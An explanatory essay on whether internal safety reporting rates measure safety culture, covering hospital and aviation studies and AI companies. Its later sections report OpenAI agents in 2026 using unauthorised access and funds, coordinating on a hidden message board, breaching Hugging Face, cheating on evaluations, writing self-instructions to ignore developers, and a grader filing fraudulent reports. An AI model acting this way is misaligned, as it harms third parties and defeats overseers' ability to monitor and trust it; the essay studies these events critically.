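# Internal Safety Reporting Rates as a Sign of Safety Culture at AI Companies

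## What an internal safety report is and why its number might measure culture

An internal safety report describes a concern, a near miss or an incident that a staff member raises inside the organisation. Hospitals and airlines have collected these reports for decades, and companies that build advanced AI now do too. Some researchers treat the number of reports as a sign of an organisation's safety culture, because they think people report more when they pay attention to risk and have little to fear from speaking up. Others think a high number is a bad sign or uninformative.

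Suppose an engineer at an AI company looks up the test results for a model released last week. The company publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but she finds that nobody ran that test on the version customers are now using. There may be an innocent explanation; perhaps an earlier version passed and someone decided that was close enough. She could ask a colleague, tell her manager, write to the compliance team, leave an anonymous message on a hotline or go to the California Attorney General. She could also do nothing, which is the easiest course and probably the safest for her career.

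The gap in the testing is the same whether she writes to compliance, asks her neighbour or keeps quiet. But the company's count of safety reports for the year goes up by one only if she writes to compliance.

### The basic terms

Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations in an organisation that determine how people treat risk when safety competes with other goals, such as a launch date. The competing goal matters because nearly everyone is careful when they don't have to give anything up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear plants, also refers to competing goals in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which defines safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that come from a shared commitment to put safety above those goals. By that definition, a safety culture is always good. Comparing companies requires a neutral sense of the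 term, in which every company has a safety culture and some have a poor one.

A good culture does not prevent accidents by itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats culture as a kind of permission that, for example, lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one. It warns that permission to raise a concern is not the same as avoiding a bad outcome. The engineer may feel free to report the missing test and still get no useful reply.

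A safety report, in the sense used here, requires a person to pass information on. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert was not a safety report, but a message about it from one of those staff to the safety team would have been.

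A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The same episode included one in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had broken rules by then, but they did not break into anyone else's systems until July, when they breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed, and concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. This is why engineers in dangerous industries care so much about near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, takes from those industries the belief that organisations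 can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they learn from near misses.

A reportable event is something that happened and should be reported under the organisation's rules or good practice, whether or not anyone reported it. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An agent's break-in is a reportable event even if no one has noticed or reported it. So a count of reports covers only part of what happened, and the share it covers, called the capture fraction, is usually unknown.

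AI companies also haven't settled what counts as a safety report. In September 2026, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Public disclosure rules are different from internal reporting rules, but if a company hasn't decided which misbehaviour is worth disclosing, its engineers will probably disagree about what is worth writing up.

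### What staff at an AI company might report

The engineer's concern, a skipped evaluation, is about how the company does its work. As far as she knows, nothing has gone wrong yet, and perhaps nothing will. Such lapses range from serious to trivial. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some of the evaluations under its own safety policy three days late, according to AI Productivity, a news site. Careful people could disagree about whether a three-day delay deserves a report. OpenAI's internal policy lists gaps in red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, among its examples of an "AI safety concern", according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

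A skipped evaluation can also be a breach of the company's safety framework, the published document that explains how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Following these frameworks used to be voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that under SB 53, a California law, a large developer can now be fined up to one million dollars per violation for failing to follow its own framework. A report of a breach may therefore be evidence that the company broke the law, which gives the engineer a stronger reason to file it but may make a nervous manager prefer that she didn't.

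Some reports concern agents that act outside their permissions. During a test on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. Forlini also describes a model that got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. These are incidents rather than near misses because the agents spent the money and took the data. In September 2026, OpenAI set up a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Employees who think the company should disclose a case and are overruled can take it to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

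### Telling a colleague, filing a report and whistleblowing

If the engineer sends a colleague a chat message about the missing test, she has used an informal channel. This may well be the best thing to do, since the colleague may know that the result is in another folder or may run the test that afternoon. But a chat message usually leaves no record that anyone would count.

A formal channel is a designated route, such as a hotline or a compliance team, that keeps a record of each report. OpenAI, for instance, has run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024. A talk with a manager is informal, but it becomes a counted report if somebody logs it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to escalate issues promptly, which in effect asks them to log these talks.

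Whistleblowing means taking a problem to an outside body, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or the press. An internal report stays within the company, and the person making it usually faces a different risk. Legal "whistleblower protection" can cover both. SB 53 protects a company's risk staff in California when they warn the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, or when they warn a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. Kodama and Chen add that large developers must also offer these staff an anonymous internal route. The count discussed here includes only internal reports, so a company whose engineers all went straight to the Attorney General would have a count of zero even if it had serious problems.

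### From a count to a rate

If a company with 400 staff and a company with 4,000 staff each receive 40 safety reports in a year, their raw counts are equal but their reporting rates are not. The smaller company receives ten reports per hundred staff and the larger receives one, so staff at the smaller company report ten times as often on average.

The reporting rate corrects for this. It is the number of safety reports in a period divided by a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong and for somebody to see it:

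reporting rate = safety reports in the period ÷ exposure in the period

Staff numbers are the easiest measure of exposure to find, but working hours or model runs may fit better, and the choice can reverse a trend. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 staff for two years while its agents go from 10,000 runs a month to 40,000, and monthly reports rise from 50 to 100. The rate doubles from 5 to 10 reports per hundred staff, but halves from 5 to 2.5 per thousand runs. Both figures are correct, so the company could publish whichever sounds better. If agents do more of the work each month, the rate per run is arguably the better measure, though people file the reports and have limited hours in which to notice problems.

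It is also hard to decide which period an incident belongs to. Of the four June incidents that OpenAI added to its public list in October 2026, it learned of three only in August or September. A tally by date of discovery would count those three in late summer. If incidents were tallied by date of occurrence, June's count would rise whenever a search of the old logs found more of them.

### Why anyone would want the number

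Outsiders have few ways to see a company's safety culture, and most involve reading what the company has written about itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks on, among other things, whether the company has a strong "speak-up culture". One framework that pointed to a policy on raising concerns scored 25%, because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score is fair for a document, but it is much weaker evidence of how staff behave, since they may ignore an excellent policy or speak freely despite a poor one. A count of internal safety reports at least records something staff did.

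Researchers with access to an organisation usually measure its culture with an anonymous questionnaire. Staff rate how much they agree with statements such as "I can admit a mistake here without being punished", and their answers give a culture score. Researchers need evidence that this score measures culture and not something else, such as how much staff like their boss.

People usually check a measure by comparing it with the outcome they care about. An employer who picks salespeople with a test, for example, can compare their scores with their sales a year later. Psychologists call the sales figure a criterion. For safety culture at AI companies, the obvious criterion is catastrophe, but catastrophes are too rare for this comparison to be useful. If five companies with a good culture each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every year and five with a bad culture each run a 2% risk, there is about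 a 22% chance that none of the ten has a catastrophe in ten years. The chance that the bad group has more catastrophes than the good group is only about 47%. Even a questionnaire that sorted the companies perfectly would therefore fail this check more often than it passed, and collecting more data would mean waiting for more catastrophes.

Psychologists had met the same difficulty with personality tests, because no outside fact establishes how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way around it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They called an attribute such as anxiety a construct, meaning something that researchers suppose people have and expect to show up in test results. A theory links the construct to other constructs and to things anyone can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these links a nomological network ("nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful",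 as Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*). Researchers test a measure by checking whether it relates to the observable things as the network predicts.

Their everyday example was the thermometer. People first knew temperature as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. A column of mercury doesn't resemble that feeling, but it rises when things feel hotter, and different observers agree on the reading. The readings also turned out to be more regular than the feeling: samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading every time, and the pressure of a gas rises almost linearly with the reading. Physicists came to trust the thermometer over the hand because its readings fit with their other observations, although no one had ever compared it with a perfect record of true temperature.

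In a network for safety culture, the reporting rate would be an expected correlate, meaning that it should rise or fall with the culture score if the score measures culture. The NRC's list of the traits of a positive safety culture includes a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and a questioning attitude that leads them to look for discrepancies. People who look for discrepancies should notice more problems, and they should report more of them if they don't fear retaliation.

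Reporting rates can be expected to correlate with safety culture, but they are not the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which two earlier researchers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. The two groups scored differently, as expected. But a perfect match between attitudes and attendance would have been suspicious, because some people attend church out of habit and some believers stay at home. Reporting rates should be interpreted with the same caution, since a conscientious team may have a quiet year and a frightened one may file reports to protect itself.

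### The prediction and its rivals

It follows that, other things equal, a higher safety culture score should go with a higher reporting rate. The researcher Amy Edmondson made this prediction familiar through a study of hospital wards.

"Other things equal" in that sentence means that the organisations or teams being compared have about the same number of reportable events relative to their exposure, similar reporting channels and similar rules about what to report. The score must also come from a source other than the reports. If the questionnaire asks people how often they file reports, a match between score and rate shows only that they remember how often they reported. The prediction is about a tendency across many teams or companies, so one company with a good score and few or no reports does not refute it.

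Even a series of studies contradicting the prediction that companies with higher questionnaire scores get more reports wouldn't settle what was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The questionnaire may not measure safety culture, good culture may not lead to more reports, or the study may have been a bad test, for example because it counted only hotline calls at a company where everyone talks to their manager. Someone determined to defend the theory could blame the study every time. Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who revises the theory after a failure must test the revised theory on new data.

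In medicine, there has been doubt for years about whether a large number of incident reports points to many errors or to a culture that encourages people to report without blame. *Can patient safety incident reports be used to compare hospital safety?* (Howell, Burns and Bouras, 2015) examined this question using English national data. There are therefore two alternatives to the prediction. The first is that more reports mean more danger, so organisations with a worse culture have more go wrong and show a higher rate. The second is that the rate depends on both how much goes wrong and how much of it people report, so the rate alone can't show whether the culture is good or bad.

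## The view that a healthier culture produces more reports

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Amy Edmondson, who as a doctoral student at Harvard helped the surgeon Lucian Leape and his colleagues measure how often hospitals make mistakes with drugs. Research on airline crews had suggested that pilots who work well together catch one another's errors, and Leape wondered whether good teamwork protected patients too. Edmondson expected that it would, but she found a significant correlation between better teamwork and more errors. She recounts this in Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, an extract from her 2023 book.

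### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Psych Safety summarizes Edmondson's 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, under the same title. The paper opens with a patient who should have been getting heparin, which prevents blood clots, after heart surgery. An evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine, a different drug, hanging in its place. By then at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient, and any of them might have noticed the error. The number of errors a hospital knows about therefore depends on how many its staff notice as well as how many they make.

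Edmondson studied eight units drawn at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in each unit. They read patients' charts and visited the staff every day, and they collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, Edmondson sent a questionnaire about teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

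She then compared how the units ranked on each rating with how they ranked on errors. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| What staff rated | Correlation with detected error rate |
|---|---|
| Coaching by the nurse manager | 0.74 |
| Direction setting | 0.74 |
| The unit's performance | 0.76 |
| Relationships within the unit | 0.74 |
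| Willingness to report errors | 0.55 (not significant) |
| Belief that mistakes are not held against you | 0.44 (not significant) |

The four correlations for leadership and teamwork were statistically significant (p < 0.03), but they are not independent evidence, because a nurse who admires her manager will probably also say her unit performs well.

Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they detected. That number depends at least on how many errors the staff make and how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. Suppose two units each make 20 errors per thousand patient days. If one unit reports 16 of them and the other reports 4, the more open unit will appear to make four times as many errors.

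Leape was sceptical at first. His study was supposed to measure the true rate of drug errors, and Edmondson, a student, was telling him that it hadn't. So she looked for further evidence.

The most useful evidence is in a note to the paper, which separates errors by how the investigators learned of them. Among errors known only because somebody volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also showed up in the charts, which could be found without a voluntary report, it was 0.31 and not significant. Unpreventable drug reactions, which staff had little reason to hide, showed no relationship with the teamwork ratings Edmondson tested. She also controlled for the severity of illness, in case the better teams had sicker patients, and the main result became slightly stronger.

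She also hired an assistant, Andy Molinsky, to observe and interview staff in each unit. He didn't know the error rates, the survey results or her new hypothesis. The manager of the unit he found most open said good care depended on a "nonpunitive environment". A nurse on the most authoritarian unit, whose mistake had harmed a patient, said her manager had put her "on trial". His ranking of the units by openness was close to their ranking by detected errors, though one unit was clearly out of place.

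This is good investigative work, but the sample is small. With eight units, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the 0.55 for willingness to report, positive or negative, about one time in six. Edmondson's later account also makes the evidence sound stronger than it does in the paper. In the 2023 extract, she cites the question about mistakes being held against people as support, though its correlation was only 0.44, and she describes Molinsky's ranking as nearly perfectly correlated with the error rates.

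The study also can't show how many errors the units made. Edmondson wrote that actual errors are "confounded inextricably" with detected ones, and that separating them is not feasible in most real organisations. Her explanation probably can't account for all the variation between units either. If all eight had made errors at the same rate, the investigators must have missed at least nine out of ten errors in the unit with the lowest count. That is a lot to miss when someone is reading the charts every day, so the units probably also made errors at different rates. Edmondson suspected that open units make fewer errors, but she called this speculation and said her data could not directly support it.

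Finally, Edmondson formed the explanation after seeing the result, so by Cronbach and Meehl's rule it needs to be tested on new data. Later studies of hospitals and corporate hotlines provide some of that data, and Edmondson's next project tested part of the mechanism.

### What the work on psychological safety added

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) named and defined what Molinsky had seen on the wards. Team psychological safety is a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, so members don't expect teammates to embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Asking for help or admitting an error can make a person look incompetent to people who influence promotions, but this risk is low in a psychologically safe team. Friendliness alone does not make a team psychologically safe, since members of a close-knit team may be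 especially reluctant to disagree with one another.

This time Edmondson set out her predictions before presenting the results. She surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that the psychologically safer ones did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and talking about errors. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when members rated it, and 35% when people outside the team did. The lower figure is more trustworthy because members filled in both scales, and their mood may have affected their answers on both. Outsiders also rated teams with more learning behaviour as performing better.

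The study supports the link between a safe climate and candour, with a larger sample and a prediction stated in advance. But Edmondson measured candour by questionnaire rather than by counting reports.

She also found that people in the same team gave similar answers, while answers varied a good deal between teams in the same company. She had seen the same pattern on the wards, and told Harvard Magazine that the differences there belonged to small groups of four to 20 people and were "very much a local phenomenon". An AI company could have a candid evaluation team and a frightened product team, and a single company-wide reporting rate would not accurately describe either one.

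### Reason's argument from information to justice

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) argues that an organisation cannot stay safe for long unless its people report. When an organisation has had no recent accidents, its people have little to remind them of danger. Reason thinks the best way to stay wary, and perhaps the only way, is to collect information about incidents and near misses and to check the system regularly. He calls an organisation that does this well an informed culture, which for most purposes he treats as the same thing as a safety culture.

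Much of that information has to come from the people who work closest to the hazards. So an informed culture needs a reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. Reason acknowledges that this doesn't come naturally. Reports are extra work, managers may ignore them, and most people would rather forget an embarrassing incident. Above all, they worry about getting themselves or their colleagues into trouble.

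That worry is why a reporting culture needs a just culture. In *Human error* (2000), Reason describes a just culture as a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He rejects a general amnesty because staff who see a reckless colleague escape punishment every day will stop believing that the system is fair. But he thinks at least 90% of unsafe acts are blameless. He bases that figure on experience rather than a count. If it is roughly right, a company that punishes every error mostly punishes people who did nothing blameworthy, and discourages everyone else from reporting.

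To find the line, Reason asks whether the person intended the action and whether they intended the harm. He also asks whether they were under the influence of alcohol or drugs, whether they knowingly broke a safe operating procedure, and whether that procedure was available and workable. He then applies Neil Johnston's "substitution test" by asking whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in those circumstances. If so, blaming the individual only distracts from what is wrong with the system.

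It is not always clear how much blame a person deserves. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out at an altitude below that of the airfield. The plane came out of the cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating himself with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. James Reason considers taking them reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for fun.

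The same questions apply to the skipped biological weapons test at the AI company. If an engineer left it out because the release checklist didn't say that a revised model needed a new test, most of her colleagues would probably have made the same mistake, and she should be able to report it safely. A manager who knew the test was required but released the model anyway to meet a launch date would be on the unacceptable side of Reason's line.

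Reason's evidence that fair treatment encourages reporting comes largely from aviation. British Airways told its flight crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported, unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. The crews' reporting rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in the airline's severe and high risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Defenders of the prediction would hope for this pattern, although the airline graded the risks itself. Reason also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions for improvement, but the accident rate did not fall significantly.

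If a safe organisation needs reports, as Reason argues, a company with hardly any is probably not safe, but one with a great many could still be failing to act on them. Reason lists a learning culture, meaning the will and competence to draw the right conclusions and make changes, as a separate requirement.

### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

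The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted such a system. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break the rules, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the agency recognised this would discourage pilots from trusting the programme. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

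A pilot who mishears an instruction, descends to the wrong altitude and climbs back before anything happens can report her mistake on a NASA form, online or on paper. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals a hazard that could affect other pilots, such as a confusing chart, they send an alert without her name to whoever can fix it. An analyst may phone her to clear up a detail. NASA then sends back the strip at the top of the form, which carries her name and the date of receipt, and keeps no copy of it. The staff delete anything else that could identify her, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

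The pilot should keep that strip. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency promises not to ask NASA for her report and not to use it against her. It may still hear about the wrong altitude from another source, however, and it can then rule that she broke the regulations. The strip proves that she reported the incident, and the FAA will neither fine her nor suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

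- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA keeps reports confidential unless they describe accidents or crimes. It forwards accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, with names attached. This is close to what Reason means by a just culture, because the FAA forgives honest errors but not deliberate ones, and pilots can read the rules before deciding whether to report.

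The number of reports has grown greatly. The monthly averages below come from NASA, except the 1995 figure, which comes from Reason, and the 2025 figure, which comes from the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) by ACSF, a charter flight safety foundation.

| Period | Reports per month (approximate) |
|---|---|
| First years of the programme | 400 |
| 1995 | 2,500 |
| 2014 | 7,500 |
| 2019 | 9,000 |
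| 2020 | 5,500 |
| 2023 | 8,800 |
| 2025, to mid-year | 11,000 |

By April 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA says pilots and other staff share what they know when they are sure their identities are protected and they won't face discipline or legal trouble. The FAA credits NASA's independence with making the promise of anonymity believable. James Reason adds that the form must be easy to fill in and that reporters must see their reports lead to action. For example, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a taxiway marking after an ASRS alert in 2023.

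NASA also treats a high volume of reports as a good sign. Walsh (2023), in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, quotes the agency calling that year's rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". NASA was comparing 2023 with 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 2019 total of 107,879. Fewer flights meant fewer events to report, so the fall and recovery are weak evidence about safety culture.

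The longer trend is more impressive, but it has several possible causes. Pilots can now file online, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own internal programmes. The promise of immunity also gives a pilot a selfish reason to file whenever she thinks the FAA might find out about a mistake, however bad her airline's culture is. ASRS does show that people will report their own mistakes in very large numbers when an organisation makes it safe and worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that the groups reporting most have the best culture.

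Even people who run reporting schemes can be unsure why reports fall. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's own programme dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested the season, better safety and better training as reasons, but conceded that members might also be reporting less of what they saw.

### The premises of the argument

The case for the prediction comes down to three premises:

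1. Reportable events are always plentiful. Even a careful team has more errors, near misses and doubts than it reports.
2. Culture changes people's willingness to report more than it changes the number of reportable events.
3. The reports that people make reach the count.

If all three are true, then a healthier culture should produce a higher reporting rate, other things equal. Critics dispute each of them.

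Events are probably plentiful on a hospital ward, where staff handle drugs all day. But a small team at an AI company might go months without noticing anything worth reporting, and its count would then depend largely on luck.

The most contested claim is that culture mainly changes people's willingness to report. Vogus and Sutcliffe, who developed a questionnaire on safety behaviour with 1,685 nurses, instead took fewer reported medication errors as a sign of better safety. Reason's work partly supports the critics. He notes that in 1995 the risk to passengers was 42 times as high on the worst airlines as on the best, and thinks that culture probably explains most of the gap. Fatal accidents are a tiny share of reportable events, but if culture can change their number that much, it may well change the number of smaller errors too. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that discussing errors openly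 can greatly reduce them in the long run, so an open team's count of reports might rise at first and fall later.

People in an open team may feel so comfortable that they just tell the person at the next desk about a problem, and it may then go uncounted. Edmondson's investigators visited every unit every day, so they had a chance to hear such remarks and write them down, but most companies have nobody doing that.

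## The views that more reports mean more danger, or mean nothing certain

The simplest explanation for a large number of safety reports is that a lot went wrong. Forty complaints of food poisoning would suggest a problem with a restaurant's food, not an open culture, and some people think many safety reports should worry a company for the same reason. Others think a high number should neither worry nor reassure anyone, because too many different things can cause it.

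### The exposure argument

An intensive care patient may receive a dozen drugs in a day, while most patients on an obstetric ward are healthy, take few drugs and soon go home. Intensive care staff therefore have many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose their unit has 50 reportable events per thousand patient days and the obstetric ward has 5. If staff in both places report one event in ten, intensive care will have 5 reports per thousand patient days and obstetrics will have 0.5. This tenfold gap comes entirely from the difference in the work, and the two units could have the same safety culture.

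Dividing by patient days doesn't remove the gap, because it counts a day on a ventilator the same as a day of recovery from a straightforward birth. The arithmetic behind the argument is short:

reporting rate = reportable events per unit of exposure × capture fraction

The reporting rate can rise because more events occur or because staff report a larger share of them. That share can't exceed 100%, but the number of events has no such limit. If staff already report 20% of events, reporting all of them would multiply the number of reports by five. A tenfold rise at that company would require the number of events to at least double.

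OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that the number of events can vary greatly. Its agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation that OpenAI ran without its full safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. A single decision about safeguards can therefore affect the number of reports more than any realistic difference in candour. If culture influences such decisions, as it probably does, a company with a bad culture could have more secretive staff than a company with a good one and still receive more reports.

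Companies also have a practical reason to treat a rise in reports as a warning. If a company mistakes a real increase in danger for good news, it may not get a chance to correct the error, whereas investigating a rise that only reflects greater candour wastes some time.

### How much of the rise at OpenAI was new danger?

The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, and they coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

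The 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October are public disclosures, and it is unclear how many began as internal safety reports. But a rise in their number could also reflect more candour, more danger or both. If a company's internal reports rise from 10 to 60 in a year, outsiders who see only those totals cannot tell how much of the rise comes from more events and how much from staff reporting a larger share of them. If staff reported 10% of events before and 60% now, there were 100 events in both years and the danger did not increase. If the share rose only to 20%, events tripled from 100 to 300.

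OpenAI clearly became more willing to look for cases and publish them. It set up its disclosures page only after the July break-in, and the six cases it added in September were the first under a new framework, as Forlini notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The framework gives the company six business days to publish a simple case and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. OpenAI has also extended its misalignment monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, Forlini reports. Any of these changes would have lengthened the list even if the agents had behaved as before.

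The company could also shorten the list again, since publication is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

There is better evidence that the agents really did get worse. In May and June OpenAI began training several new research models, one of which later drove the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to this model, using monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They found that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on, as did complex cheating, such as hunting for hidden files or evaluation code. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but it covers only one training run, and OpenAI had tuned the monitors with hindsight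 to catch these kinds of behaviour.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company had lacked sufficient security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts put more weight on the lack of controls and think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents.

This information isn't enough to calculate how much of the list reflects candour and how much danger. The list is probably long in large part because OpenAI decided to search for incidents and publish them, since it had no such list before July. But a company can disclose a break-in only if one happened, and data from the monitors suggest that misbehaviour was increasing before anyone decided to publish it.

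### Who noticed

If staff had noticed most of the cases, the list would be some evidence of how staff behave. But in the episodes with a known history, staff often got involved late or not at all. The agents had built the message board in Artifactory, a store of software packages. Staff saw the board in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it when the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team wiped the board when it rebuilt the store, but the agents soon made another.

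Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later an automated alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI's investigators connected the two. According to SiliconANGLE, outsiders also documented the agents' posts on the German wiki by rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the six cases from September during training or evaluation, but either a person or a program could have spotted them. OpenAI learned in September of an agent's unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, almost three months after it happened.

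If a company counts automated alerts together with staff reports, its total will rise whenever it switches on another monitor. Adding monitors may be excellent practice, but a researcher could learn very little from the increase about whether engineers feel able to speak up. Monitors can also fail. When one OpenAI model got around the access controls of a government website, the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. On 6 October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

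It is also hard to say what counts as one case. In one of the 19, OpenAI found 27 summaries where a model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore developers' messages. Another case covers file uploads in both October and January, which may be why Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October while Forlini dates it to January. A reporting rate needs a rule for counting cases, and two companies with different rules could report the same year as 19 cases or as several hundred.

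### Severity as a partial answer

People who think candour explains a rise in reports can reply that candour and danger should affect reports differently. Staff can hide a small mistake more easily than a disaster, so if they become more willing to report, most of the additional reports should concern minor events. If the work becomes more dangerous, reports of serious events should rise as well.

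Suppose a company receives 100 reports one year, 10 of them serious, and 200 the next. If danger of every kind had doubled, about 20 of the 200 should be serious. If staff had become more candid but were already reporting nearly every serious event, the number of serious reports should stay near 10. At British Airways in the 1990s, reports rose while the number the airline graded as severe or high risk fell, which is even more encouraging.

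This is a sensible check, and a company that publishes a total without a breakdown by severity leaves out the more useful part. But the check only works if people nearly always report serious events, and at OpenAI they didn't always notice them. The company rated two of the four June incidents it added in October as critical. It had missed three of the four at the time, so at least one critical incident went unnoticed for more than a month. Hospitals have the same problem, and the evidence there is much better.

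### The 86 percent of harm that hospital staff did not report

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) directly measured the fraction of harmful events that hospitals' reporting systems captured. Federal investigators took a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and doctors examined the suspicious cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Some of the harm was temporary, and some was no one's fault.

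The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had a record of each event, and 189 hospitals answered, covering 293 events. All 189 had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the events, or 14%. They had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which killed or permanently disabled a patient.

The investigators asked why, but the answers came from hospital administrators and not from the staff who had stayed silent.

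| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| **Staff did not see the event as reportable** | **62%** |
| No visible error had caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
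| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |
| **Staff usually report such events but did not this time** | **25%** |

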